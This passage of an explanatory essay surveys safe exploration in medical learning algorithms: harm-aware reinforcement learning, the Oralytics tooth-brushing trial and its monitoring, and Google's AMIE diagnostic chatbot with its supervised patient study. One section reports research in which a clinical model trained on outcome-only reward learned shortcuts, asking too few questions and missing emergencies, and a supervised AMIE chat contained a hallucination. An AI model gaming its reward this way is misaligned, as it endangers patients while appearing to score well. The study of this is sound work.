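A company can offset a morning's losses with an afternoon's gains, but if the tenth patient in a clinic gets a treatment that fails, the results of the previous nine don't help that person. The rule protects the group's overall results, and through them the hospital's, but it doesn't protect any individual patient. It would be satisfied even if every experimental treatment failed, as long as enough other patients received standard care in between.

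The situation is different when all ten choices concern the same person, as when someone with a stimulator tries ten settings in an afternoon. The patient who undergoes the bad trial also benefits from what is learned. Even then, an acceptable average across the ten settings is poor protection against a lasting injury.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a patient as harmed if the chosen treatment gives a worse result than a reference treatment would have given the same person. In their made-up example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total score, 30, but half of the eight decisions leave someone worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication for the second decision lowers the score to 29 and halves the harm. An algorithm that maximizes only the total score would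 choose surgery both times.

Their method subtracts a penalty from each result in proportion to the estimated harm rate. Nobody can observe that rate directly, because a patient who has surgery never shows what medication would have done. With outcomes that follow a bell curve, they estimate it as

harm rate = Φ[(*r′* − *r*)/σ], with σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here *r* and *r′* are the average results of the new and the reference treatment, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The correlation ρ measures how strongly doing well on one treatment goes with doing well on the other in the same person, and it can't be estimated from ordinary data.

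The estimated share of patients harmed depends heavily on ρ. Suppose a new treatment is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each treatment have a standard deviation of 2 points. The new treatment harms 36% of patients if ρ is 0, 13% if ρ is 0.9, and nobody if ρ is 1. The same trial results are consistent with all three values, so Li and colleagues' recommendation to try a range is sensible. Nerve stimulation makes this less of a problem because one patient can try both settings on the same day, which comes close to observing both outcomes.

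They tested the method on HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months, although the paper calls this a real-world application. A policy that ignored harm scored 6.06, with an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. The harm-aware policies scored 6% to 19% lower, with harm rates between 6.5% and 13.0%. Treatment as recorded did worse on both measures, scoring 3.35 with a harm rate of 38.3%.

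These figures come from weighted importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's doubtful 84.5. The comparison policies' harm rates are also identical to three decimal places at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although under the formula they should change with ρ. If the researchers calculated them only once, the comparisons at the other values of ρ use mismatched harm rates. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

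Even this approach doesn't protect a particular person. The harm rate is measured across everyone with the same recorded state, and the policy treats them all alike, so the approach lowers the number of people harmed without identifying them.

### When the starting point or the map is wrong

SafeOpt's proof assumes that the first setting is safe, so its guarantee doesn't hold if that setting is harmful. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received the first human dose of an antibody called TGN1412. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, yet all six volunteers went into intensive care with organ failure. Starting a stimulator at 1 volt is much safer because doctors have used that setting on many people, but a new drug or device has no such history.

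The London trial also shows why feedback has to be prompt. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, and by the time the first man fell ill, the others had already received the drug. A stepwise search has the same problem whenever harm takes longer to appear than the gap between steps. If a side effect takes a week to appear and the algorithm raises the dose daily, the patient will be seven steps higher before the first warning. Tremor usually responds to brain stimulation within minutes, but dystonia, another disorder treated this way, can take weeks or months to respond.

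The response must also be smooth. In the comfort example, suppose comfort falls by 3 points per mA instead of the assumed 2. At 3 mA it would be 4, below the limit, but the algorithm would have classified that setting as safe. Some harms begin abruptly. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge note that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. Twenty comfortable settings in a row may give very little indication of how close the next one is to that point, and a model that estimates smoothness from those results may overestimate it.

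A fallback helps with some of this. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which explores with one policy and keeps a cautious one in reserve. Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the total would reach a set limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. Other systems hand the decision to a clinician at that point. SOOPER did well on standard benchmarks and on physical hardware, but nobody has tried it on patients. It needs a cautious policy that is safe from the start and known limits on how sharply the system can change, so it still depends on assumptions, though different ones. Its limit also applies to expected harm, so some individuals could again do much worse than average.

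### The price of caution

Caution makes learning slower. In the StageOpt study, the patient went through about 400 trials before the algorithm outperformed the physicians, and the algorithm used most of them to find out which settings were safe. Tests at the edge of the safe set are often the least comfortable for the patient, and some can't lead to a better treatment because the best setting lies well inside the set. In phase 1 cancer trials, caution means that the first patients often get doses too low to help them.

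A stricter safety standard can keep a system from finding the best setting. In one simulation, Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with an older method that limits the risk of each test separately. To give the same protection over 100 tests, the older method had to limit the risk to 0.1% per test, and it never found the best setting.

The formal guarantees are more expensive still. The 2015 proof for SafeOpt requires

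β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ)

where *B* limits how complicated the response can be, γ measures how much the tests can reveal, *t* is the number of tests and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For the tenth test, with δ at 5% and γ at just 1, the range around each estimate would have to extend more than 200 standard deviations in both directions. A search that cautious would hardly move. The 2018 formula for StageOpt is far less demanding, but it still needs *B*, which nobody knows for a new patient. Anyone who picks a practical value by judgement, such as two standard deviations, gets a sensible search without the proof.

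Some better settings stay out of reach however long the search runs. Suppose the upper contacts of an electrode help a patient, the lower ones help more, and every pattern in between is painful. An algorithm that starts with the upper contacts and must never cause pain can't reach the lower ones. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this and guarantee only the best setting that a safe path can reach. A doctor who knows the anatomy might try the lower contacts at a very low current, which would give the algorithm a second place to start.

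## Tooth-brushing prompts: an algorithm that experiments on trial participants

Developers change stimulator settings in small steps because a bad setting can hurt the patient. An algorithm can experiment on people much more freely when every option is close to harmless, and researchers have mostly allowed this with phone messages. One of the best-documented cases is Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. A badly timed prompt may annoy someone, and too many may lead them to ignore the app, but neither does lasting damage.

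*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm's first full trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 people at risk of dental disease from university dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm chose whether to send a prompt for the hour before the person usually brushed. Some prompts were about winning a gift for oneself or a charity, and others asked a question or gave feedback on recent brushing. An engineering fault ruined seven participants' data, leaving 72 participants for analysis, with 140 decisions each.

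The trial is registered as *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*. A micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every decision, rather than once as in an ordinary trial. This trial did so more than 10,000 times. Researchers can then compare a person's brushing after a prompt with the same person's brushing without one, and see whether prompts work better in some situations than in others. The design suits treatments with quick, short-lived effects. It is poor at showing whether ten weeks of prompts change a habit, because everyone in the trial gets some prompts.

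### How the algorithm estimates the effect of a prompt

The reward is based on brushing quality, measured in seconds. The algorithm predicts it with a linear model:

expected reward = *f*(*s*)·α₀ + π *f*(*s*)·α₁ + (*a* − π) *f*(*s*)·β

Here *a* is 1 if the algorithm sends a prompt and 0 if not, and π is the probability that it sends one. The features *f*(*s*) are five numbers describing the situation: whether it is morning or evening, how well the person has brushed over the past week, how many prompts they received in that time, whether they opened the app the day before, and a constant. The algorithm learns the weights α₀, α₁ and β.

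Only the last term matters for the decision. The quantity *f*(*s*)·β is the advantage of a prompt, meaning how much the prompt changes the expected reward in that situation. The model multiplies it by *a* − π instead of *a* because *a* − π averages to zero over the random draws, so an error in the rest of the formula doesn't systematically distort the estimated effect of prompting.

Brushing varies a lot for reasons unrelated to prompts. The developers assumed a standard deviation of about 62 seconds from one session to the next. With prompts at half of all sessions, it would take about 620 decisions for a 10-second effect to reach twice its standard error, but one participant supplies only 140. The algorithm therefore pooled everyone's data. Every Sunday morning it updated a single model from all results so far and used it for all participants until the next Sunday.

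The algorithm had little data to learn from when the first participants joined, so the developers also gave it a starting estimate. They assumed that a prompt would add about 53 seconds if the person had opened the app the day before and nothing otherwise, with wide uncertainty in both cases.

### From an estimate to a probability

Thompson's 1933 rule gives a treatment to a share of patients equal to the probability that it is better. The modern version does this separately for each situation. Suppose that for one participant on one evening, the estimated advantage of a prompt is 0.5, in arbitrary units, with a standard deviation of 1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability that the true advantage is positive is Φ(0.5/1), or about 69%. Ordinary Thompson sampling would send the prompt with that probability. A program can do this by drawing a random value from the bell curve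 and sending the prompt if the value is positive.

The rule explores most when the evidence is weakest. An estimate of zero gives a 50% chance of a prompt, and the chance moves towards 0 or 100% as evidence builds up.

Oralytics changed the rule in two ways. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, give the formula. Instead of counting every positive advantage as 1 and every negative one as 0, the algorithm averages a smooth curve over the range of plausible advantages *x*:

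ρ(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6 / [1 + *c* exp(−*bx*)]ᵏ

The curve, and so the probability of a prompt, stays between 0.2 and 0.8. The constant *b* sets how steep the curve is, while *c* and *k* set its shape. The table uses 1 for all three as an illustration.

| Estimated advantage | Standard deviation | Chance that a prompt helps | Probability of sending, limits only | Probability of sending, smoothing and limits |
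|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 69% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 80% | 76% |

So the evening prompt that had a 69% chance of helping is sent with a probability of 56%. A steeper curve would raise this to at most 61%. A simple cut-off that kept probabilities between 20% and 80% would have left it at 69%. The developers had used such a cut-off, with limits of 10% and 90%, in earlier simulations for *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022).

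The smoothing helps when prompts make no difference. In that case, the estimated advantage divided by its standard deviation remains noise however much data the trial collects. Under the ordinary rule, one run could end up sending prompts 10% of the time and an identical run 90% of the time. Under the smooth rule, both runs settle near the same probability as their estimates approach zero. *reBandit* (2024), which describes the algorithm for a similar trial on cannabis use, gives this consistency as the reason for smoothing, because it makes later statistical analysis more reliable.

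The third row of the table shows a drawback of smoothing. The algorithm is practically certain that the prompt helps, but it sends the prompt only 57% of the time because the benefit is small compared with the scale of the curve. With smoothing, the probability of sending a prompt depends on the size of the benefit as well as on how sure the algorithm is that there is one.

### What participants give up for better data

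*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that a learning algorithm in a trial must both protect participants and keep the data useful for later analysis. These two requirements, together called algorithm fidelity, conflict once the algorithm has a good estimate of what works, because participants would then do best if it exploited that estimate, but researchers still need both prompted and unprompted sessions to compare.

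The 80% limit resolves this partly in the researchers' favour. If a prompt adds 20 seconds to someone's brushing, leaving it out one time in five shortens their brushing by an average of 4 seconds per session. Someone who gets no benefit from prompts will still receive about 28 of them over the trial.

In return, the researchers can compare prompted and unprompted sessions in every situation. For a given precision, an 80:20 split needs about 1.6 times as many decisions as an even one, a 95:5 split needs 5.3 times as many, and a 99:1 split needs 25 times as many. Without a limit, the comparison would be weakest in the situations where the algorithm was most confident, including any where it was wrong. The limit also lets the algorithm detect if people stop responding to prompts that used to work.

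The design of Oralytics also helps with off-policy evaluation. Researchers who evaluate a sepsis policy have to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose each dose, but the Oralytics software recorded the exact probability of every prompt. Since no action had a probability below 0.2, no single decision can get a weight above 5. A sequence of 140 decisions would still be harder to evaluate than a sepsis record, but the main research question is how one prompt affects the next brushing session.

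### Decisions made before the trial

An algorithm that looked only at the next session would send a prompt whenever it expected a few more seconds of brushing, even if the participant was getting tired of them. To discourage this, the developers subtracted a penalty for burden:

reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt

The algorithm subtracts nothing from the reward when it sends no prompt. When it sends one, it subtracts a fixed amount if the person has lately brushed well and received many prompts. It subtracts a second amount if recent prompts exceed another threshold, however well the person brushes. These deductions substitute for planning ahead. Oralytics could hardly have learned long-term effects from 140 noisy decisions per person, so the developers built in their own estimate of them. If prompts are more tiresome than the developers assumed, the algorithm will send too many,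 and the reward won't directly show it.

The developers chose among possible designs in a simulator. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* reports that they had data from an earlier study of 32 people's brushing over 28 days. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that developers generally build simulated users from earlier data, then vary what they don't know, such as how strongly people respond to prompts, how much they differ and how often data go missing. They look for an algorithm that does reasonably well in all of these versions. The gap between simulation and reality matters less here than in diabetes, because an error leads only to some poorly timed messages.

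Pooling data across participants performed best in every version of the Oralytics simulator. After the trial, Trella and colleagues checked the choice with a new simulator fitted to the 72 participants. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, and 500 simulated trials were enough to detect the difference. But the quarter of participants who brushed least gained nothing measurable, and a third of a second makes almost no practical difference to people who average about 69 seconds when dentists recommend two minutes.

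The researchers registered the algorithm in advance and did not change its rules during the trial. US policy requires trials funded by the National Institutes of Health to register, and the algorithm was part of the treatment being tested. If staff had adjusted it whenever it behaved oddly, nobody could have said afterwards what the trial had tested. Registration fixed how the algorithm learned, but its estimates still changed every Sunday. Regulators accept similar advance plans for some medical software that changes after release.

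Bugs can still force a change to the algorithm. During MiWaves, the cannabis trial, developers found that the algorithm sometimes had the wrong time of day. They fixed the bug, gave the corrected algorithm a new version number and recorded the switch, so that analysts could tell which version had made each decision.

### When the software breaks

A fixed algorithm has to keep working without improvised repairs, so Oralytics had three fallbacks. The main one was a schedule for the next 70 days, which the system created every morning. If the phone couldn't get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had. The system used the latest data for that day's two decisions. For the next two weeks, it used the person's most recent brushing record and assumed they hadn't opened the app. After that, it decided by coin toss.

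If the system couldn't produce a schedule at all, it decided every prompt by coin toss. If data arrived damaged or not at all, it stored whatever it had but didn't learn from it. All three fallbacks came into use:

| Fault | Duration | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning service went down | Two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024 | 23, then 24 | Last schedule stored on the phone |
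| Database could not be read | Three separate days | 1, 1 and 5 | Coin toss |
| Data on app use missing | Six days in November and two in December | 1 each time | Data stored but not used for learning |

Together these faults affected about 2% of the days that participants spent in the trial. One occurred because, as more people joined, the learning service sent more requests than another part of the system would accept, and the extra requests came back empty.

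Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe how staff found such problems. They sorted possible faults by urgency. Red faults, such as a flood of prompts, harm participants' experience or the data and need fixing at once. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, but a fallback can take over until they are fixed. Green faults need only a written record so that analysts can allow for them later. The software emailed staff when it detected a fault, and staff also checked a dashboard every day.

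Staff caught one of the more serious failures early in the trial, when they saw on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that collected its schedules didn't wait long enough to receive them all, so it sent some phones blank schedules. The team fixed the problem on the next business day.

In MiWaves, which had 122 participants aged 18 to 25, the teams removed some fraudulent participants on the first day but didn't update the algorithm's list of participants. As a result, the algorithm gave one participant the decision meant for another. The error lasted up to a day and did little harm because the decision was whether to send a message about cannabis.

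The monitoring didn't prevent all data loss. The engineering fault ruined the data of seven Oralytics participants, nearly 9% of the total. Some brushing sessions were also lost because the toothbrush had no memory to store them when it couldn't transmit them.

One of the clean results is hard to believe. MiWaves had a red alert for anyone who received prompts at more than 80% or less than 20% of decisions in a week, and Trella and colleagues report that no such problem occurred. But a fair coin tossed 14 times has a 1.3% chance of landing the same way at least 12 times. With 122 people over four weeks, chance alone should have triggered the alert about six times. Either the check didn't work as described or staff didn't count these alerts as problems.

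### Did it learn anything?

An algorithm's estimates always change as data come in, so noise can look like learning. Trella and colleagues tested for this by re-sampling. They picked 16 situations, combining morning or evening, poor or good recent brushing, few or many recent prompts, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. For each situation, they altered the simulator so that prompts had no effect in it, then simulated the whole trial 500 times. If the real estimates moved well outside the range of the simulated ones, the algorithm had probably learned something.

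They highlight three situations:

- In the evening, for someone who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app, the algorithm learned that a prompt helps. The simulated trials without an effect rarely looked like this.
- In the morning, for someone who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts nearly half the time and had opened the app, it learned that a prompt doesn't help. This also looked real.
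- In the morning, for a poor brusher who had received many prompts and hadn't opened the app, the estimates rose steadily in favour of prompting, but the simulated trials produced the same pattern by chance.

The second result is the most interesting, because the developers' starting estimate favoured sending prompts to people who had just opened the app. The trial data seem to have contradicted that estimate, and only an algorithm that kept trying both options could have corrected it.

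The evidence is still modest. Trella and colleagues judged the 16 comparisons from plots, without a formal test, and one of 16 would stand out by chance at the usual 5% level. The situations also aren't independent, because the model describes all of them with the same five weights. The simulator matched the real data well on average, with no brushing in 47.3% of sessions compared with 47.7% in the trial. But its developers designed it so that a prompt could never make someone brush less, so it can't represent a person who stops brushing because the prompts irritate them.

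The algorithm can also learn something real without improving anyone's teeth. Trella and colleagues left the trial's main question, whether a prompt improves the next brushing session, to a separate analysis planned in advance. The trial couldn't show whether learning worked better than sending prompts at random, because every participant had the same algorithm.

### A second phase, later than planned

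The team planned to start a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025. A trial that appears to be this one entered the US registry in September 2025, according to Syfrah (2025), with the same lead investigator, Vivek Shetty, and two community clinics in California. BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists a November 2025 start. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a later version of the entry, lists a January 2026 start and completion in September 2027. Decentrialz's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists the trial as enrolling by invitation.

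The later trial will compare two groups, 230 adults in total, who will all have the toothbrush and an app that records their brushing. One group will get personalised coaching, which includes feedback, educational messages and prompts. The other will get ordinary instruction in oral hygiene, according to Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*. This comparison can show whether the whole package improves brushing, which the first trial could not. But because no group gets the same messages at random or fixed times, it can't show how much the learning algorithm contributes. When to send prompts is still an open question for the team. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (July 2026), Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues called it a central challenge for this kind of treatment.

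### Diabetes pills, salt and heart patients

Researchers have used similar algorithms where the outcome matters more. The REINFORCE trial (Lauffenburger and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) randomised 60 people with poorly controlled diabetes to receive either text messages about taking their medication or no messages. Electronic pill bottles recorded when participants opened them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used these records to personalise the content of the texts. After adjustment, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group that received messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1).

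The experiment was about as safe as Oralytics, even though missing diabetes pills can do far more harm than missing a minute of brushing. The algorithm varied the wording of a text and had no control over the drug or the dose, so a poor choice of message would probably leave someone about as well off as no message. But the trial has the same weakness as the second phase of Oralytics: the comparison group got no texts, so ordinary reminders might have worked as well.

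A trial on dietary salt is better designed to answer that question. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth intervention* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure. Half the participants get an app alone. The other half also get notifications when their phone detects that they have arrived at a grocery store or restaurant. For the first two months, the app sends these notifications 80% of the time. The trial then randomises this half again, either to continue as before or to switch to a learning algorithm based on Thompson sampling. Comparing these two groups can show what the learning adds.

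The algorithm learns slowly because it updates only two and four months after a person joins. The team expected two to four store or restaurant visits a week, so someone might provide 16 to 32 decisions before the first update. Only three to six of those would be decisions not to send a notification. After that, the probability of sending one can rise to 95%. This limit favours current participants more than the Oralytics limit does, but it makes comparisons weaker.

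Its reward is also a less direct measure of the intended outcome. The phone can't measure salt intake, so the algorithm gets a reward if the person opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app. The algorithm would count this success as a failure and send fewer notifications. The researchers accept this partly because fewer messages would also reduce annoyance.

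The next step may involve sicker people. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial, ADAPT, with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients over about 36 weeks. Half of them will get activity suggestions, decided at first by a coin toss and later by a learning algorithm. These are still only messages, but a heart patient who follows one on a bad day could come to harm, so it matters more than with tooth-brushing prompts which suggestions the developers allow.

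### Why this doesn't work for dangerous drugs

The 20% minimum is acceptable in Oralytics because sending a prompt and not sending one are both acceptable. Suppose an algorithm chose between two insulin doses in the same way, and the worse dose caused a severe low once in every 100 uses. Even if the algorithm knew from the first day which dose was worse, it would still have to give each person that dose about 28 times in 140 decisions. Among 79 participants, collecting better data this way would cause about 22 severe lows. In the Michigan ECMO trial, a 20% minimum would have produced more control patients and probably more deaths.

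Removing the minimum would not be enough to make the method safe. Thompson sampling explores most when it has the least data, so it would give a dangerous drug about as often as a safe one until patients had been hurt. Oralytics also updates only once a week, so patients could receive many more doses before the algorithm responded to the first injury. Its burden penalty lowers a bad action's score but does not rule the action out.

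The fallbacks would also have to change. A coin toss is a reasonable way to decide whether to send a reminder, but a broken insulin pump needs to fall back on a known safe dose or an alarm. On the first day of MiWaves, one participant got the decision meant for another, which would have been a medication error if the decision had been a dose.

Trella and colleagues acknowledge in their fidelity paper that when an action can have side effects, as a drug can, the trial has to restrict the available actions according to the patient's condition. Doctors would first rule out everything unsafe for that patient, and the algorithm could then randomise among the rest. This works well when doctors already know what is safe and only need to find the best of several reasonable treatments, but with a new drug or an unfamiliar dose, safety is often the main thing they don't know.

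## AMIE: from simulated consultations to supervised patients

Oralytics only decided whether to send a prompt. But a chatbot that interviews patients can produce almost any sentence, so doctors can't approve a list of safe actions in advance. Developers instead let it make its early mistakes with simulated patients, then have a doctor watch its conversations with real ones.

Google's AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is the best-documented example. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. In a typed chat, AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history, then lists possible diagnoses. A poor question wastes a minute of the patient's time, but the serious risks are that AMIE misses an emergency or frightens someone needlessly.

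### Training on invented patients

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describe how an early version learned. Its training data included real medical conversations, but the developers wanted it to practise on many more illnesses and situations, so they generated extra dialogues in a loop:

1. A language model plays a patient, and AMIE plays the doctor.
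2. A critic, also a model, comments on AMIE's side of the conversation.
3. AMIE uses the comments to produce a better version of the dialogue.
4. The developers add the improved dialogues to the training data, train AMIE further, and start again.

AMIE explores in a simulator, so it can ask a clumsy question or jump to a diagnosis without hurting anyone. But the diabetes simulators used equations for glucose and insulin that researchers could check against blood tests. Here, language models generate the patient's answers and the critic's comments from what they have learned about how patients talk and what good doctors do. If both models wrongly treat chest pain as a necessary sign of a heart attack, AMIE will practise the same mistake thousands of times.

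Tu and colleagues found that the critic's feedback improved the simulated dialogues on four measures of quality. Another model scored the dialogues, though its ratings agreed well with those of specialist doctors. In further simulations, AMIE handled many kinds of patient personality, but its diagnoses got worse when the simulated patient had poor English.

### When the reward teaches shortcuts

A critic can object to how AMIE reached a diagnosis, but many developers use reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, which is easier to score. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) tested how this affects a model that must decide how many questions to ask.

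They used a small medical language model and three simulated tasks: reviewing a prescription refill, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and setting the dose of a blood thinner. Each case has a hidden condition. The model can ask about one finding at a time, and then it has to choose an action. Its reward is

reward = *U* − 0.03 × number of questions

where *U* is the value of the chosen action for a patient with that hidden condition. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could also calculate the best possible strategy.

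In one emergency case of abdominal pain, the best strategy asks four questions, chooses emergency treatment and scores 0.83. The model trained on this reward most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, which scored 0.17. The table gives the results for the whole chest and abdominal task, in which the best strategy asks about 3.9 questions.

| Training | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
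|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Reward for the outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Extra credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately, best version | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately, final version | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

Rewarding only the outcome raised the average score but made the model worse at emergencies. The average still rose because high-risk cases made up only 2 of the 60 in the test. Scoring 0.06 lower on each of them reduces the average by 0.002, while asking 0.7 fewer questions per case raises it by about 0.02, roughly ten times as much.

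The remedy in the third row pays the model for questions that reduce uncertainty:

training reward = *U* − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × (fall in entropy)

Entropy measures how uncertain the hidden condition still is, given the answers so far. The weight λ must be set carefully. In the blood-thinner task, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33, and each question carried a penalty of 0.03. With λ at 0.03, the credit for a useful question was 0.01, and the model asked only 1.2 questions per case. At 0.1, the credit just offset the penalty, and the model asked 2.7, close to the best strategy's 2.8. At 0.2, it asked 4.1, which was too many.

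Murphy and Saenz also trained asking and deciding separately, and call the two phases exploration and exploitation. Exploring here means learning about one patient's condition, which takes some of the patient's time but is much safer than trying a drug whose effects are uncertain. The separately trained model did best on emergencies for a while, but lost that advantage by the end of training. It also questioned patients with minor problems for far too long.

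Starting with a careful model didn't solve the problem. In the refill task, the researchers first trained a model on examples of good questioning, then applied reinforcement learning with the outcome-only reward. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. They also trained a diagnostic model on examples without any high-risk cases. It never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no correct emergency decision to reward.

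The high-risk figures for diagnosis rest on two cases, and most of the experiments used a single training run. The cases are synthetic, each finding is either present or absent, and the researchers chose the values of *U*. Murphy and Saenz don't present any of this as evidence about patient care. The result for the 35 moderate-risk cases is stronger. With the outcome-only reward, at least one of 12 attempts roughly matched the best strategy's score in 38% of cases, and with credit for questions this rose to 67%. I find the explanation for the shortcuts more persuasive than any single number, because it applies wherever emergencies are rare and questions are penalized.

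### Actors and guideline cases

In AMIE's next test, by Tu and colleagues, actors played patients in 159 cases, each once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors. The actors didn't know which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in whether the patient got appropriate advice to seek more urgent care or in whether the consultation was free of made-up information, which are two of the most important measures for safety.

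The doctors had to type, which is not how they normally see patients, and this probably held them back. Given transcripts of the doctors' consultations, AMIE diagnosed about as well as it did from its own. So AMIE was better than the doctors at interpreting the information patients gave, though no better at getting it from them.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended research on AMIE from diagnosis to ongoing treatment. It compared a newer version of AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases, each with three visits. Between visits, the actor's symptoms changed or test results came in. One component of AMIE held the conversation, and another looked up clinical guidelines and wrote the plan.

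Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95%, 96% and 98% of cases at the three visits, compared with 72%, 80% and 81% for the doctors. The largest gap was in precision. A precise plan names the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days. At the first visit, 96% of AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough, compared with 62% of the doctors'.

AMIE adjusted each plan to new results, but it didn't learn online, because nothing that happened to one patient changed how it treated the next. The cases also suited AMIE, because the researchers wrote them to reflect published British guidelines and its planning component was designed to search such guidelines. The doctors could consult the guidelines too, but a program can read hundreds of pages during a consultation. Real patients often have several illnesses whose guidelines conflict.

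AMIE and the doctors both did less well on a separate test of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. With reference material available, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly and the doctors 47.8%. AMIE still made enough errors that someone needs to check its prescriptions.

### Real patients, with a doctor watching

The first real patients chatted with AMIE between April and November 2025, at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) described the study in detail before it appeared in *The Lancet* on 8 October 2026.

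The version of AMIE that these patients used ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training, and had not been through the training loop described above. The developers refined its instructions using simulated patients and doctors' comments.

All the patients had booked an urgent appointment for a single new problem, and clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. Up to five days before the visit, the patients chatted with AMIE from home. AMIE took a history and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the doctor, who was supposed to receive a transcript and summary beforehand. It also wrote a management plan, but the researchers kept this from the patient and doctor.

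A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen and had to stop it in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- the chat caused the patient significant distress
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

Afterwards, the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The team reviewed all the data from the first ten patients before recruiting more.

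Of 114 people who enrolled and started a chat, 100 finished it. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The other two wanted help with a pregnancy-related problem and a mental health problem, both of which the study excluded. Two of the 100 never had their appointment, which left 98 for analysis.

The study also excluded children, people whose main language wasn't English, patients new to the practice, and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

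### No stops in 98 chats

No physician stopped any of the 98 chats on safety grounds. By the rule of three, this result is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so at that rate a chat before every visit would have led to about 44 stops.

After 50 chats, AMIE had become so slow that the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3% figure comes from counting all 98 patients as if they had used the same system. Each model alone has only about 50 clean chats, so its rate could be as high as 6%.

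Chats could also go wrong without being stopped. Supervisors noted one hallucination (a made-up statement) and gave clinical clarifications in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or supplemented up to six chats. If the number was six of 98, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%.

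The March account described only three such remarks. One physician asked further questions and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected a message that described a past operation as if it were still to come. In the first two cases, a patient chatting alone would have had nobody to ask those questions or give that advice.

The supervisors could correct mistakes right after the chat, so they had less reason to interrupt. The number of interruptions also depends on how reliably they noticed errors. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that patients knew a doctor was watching, and so may have been less likely to argue with AMIE or test it with things they had read online.

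Two of the 114 people had a different problem from the one on their appointment record, and nobody had tested AMIE on it. The researchers were right to remove them from the study, but a clinic that used AMIE routinely would keep getting such patients and would need a way to spot them without a physician on the call.

### How often the diagnosis was right

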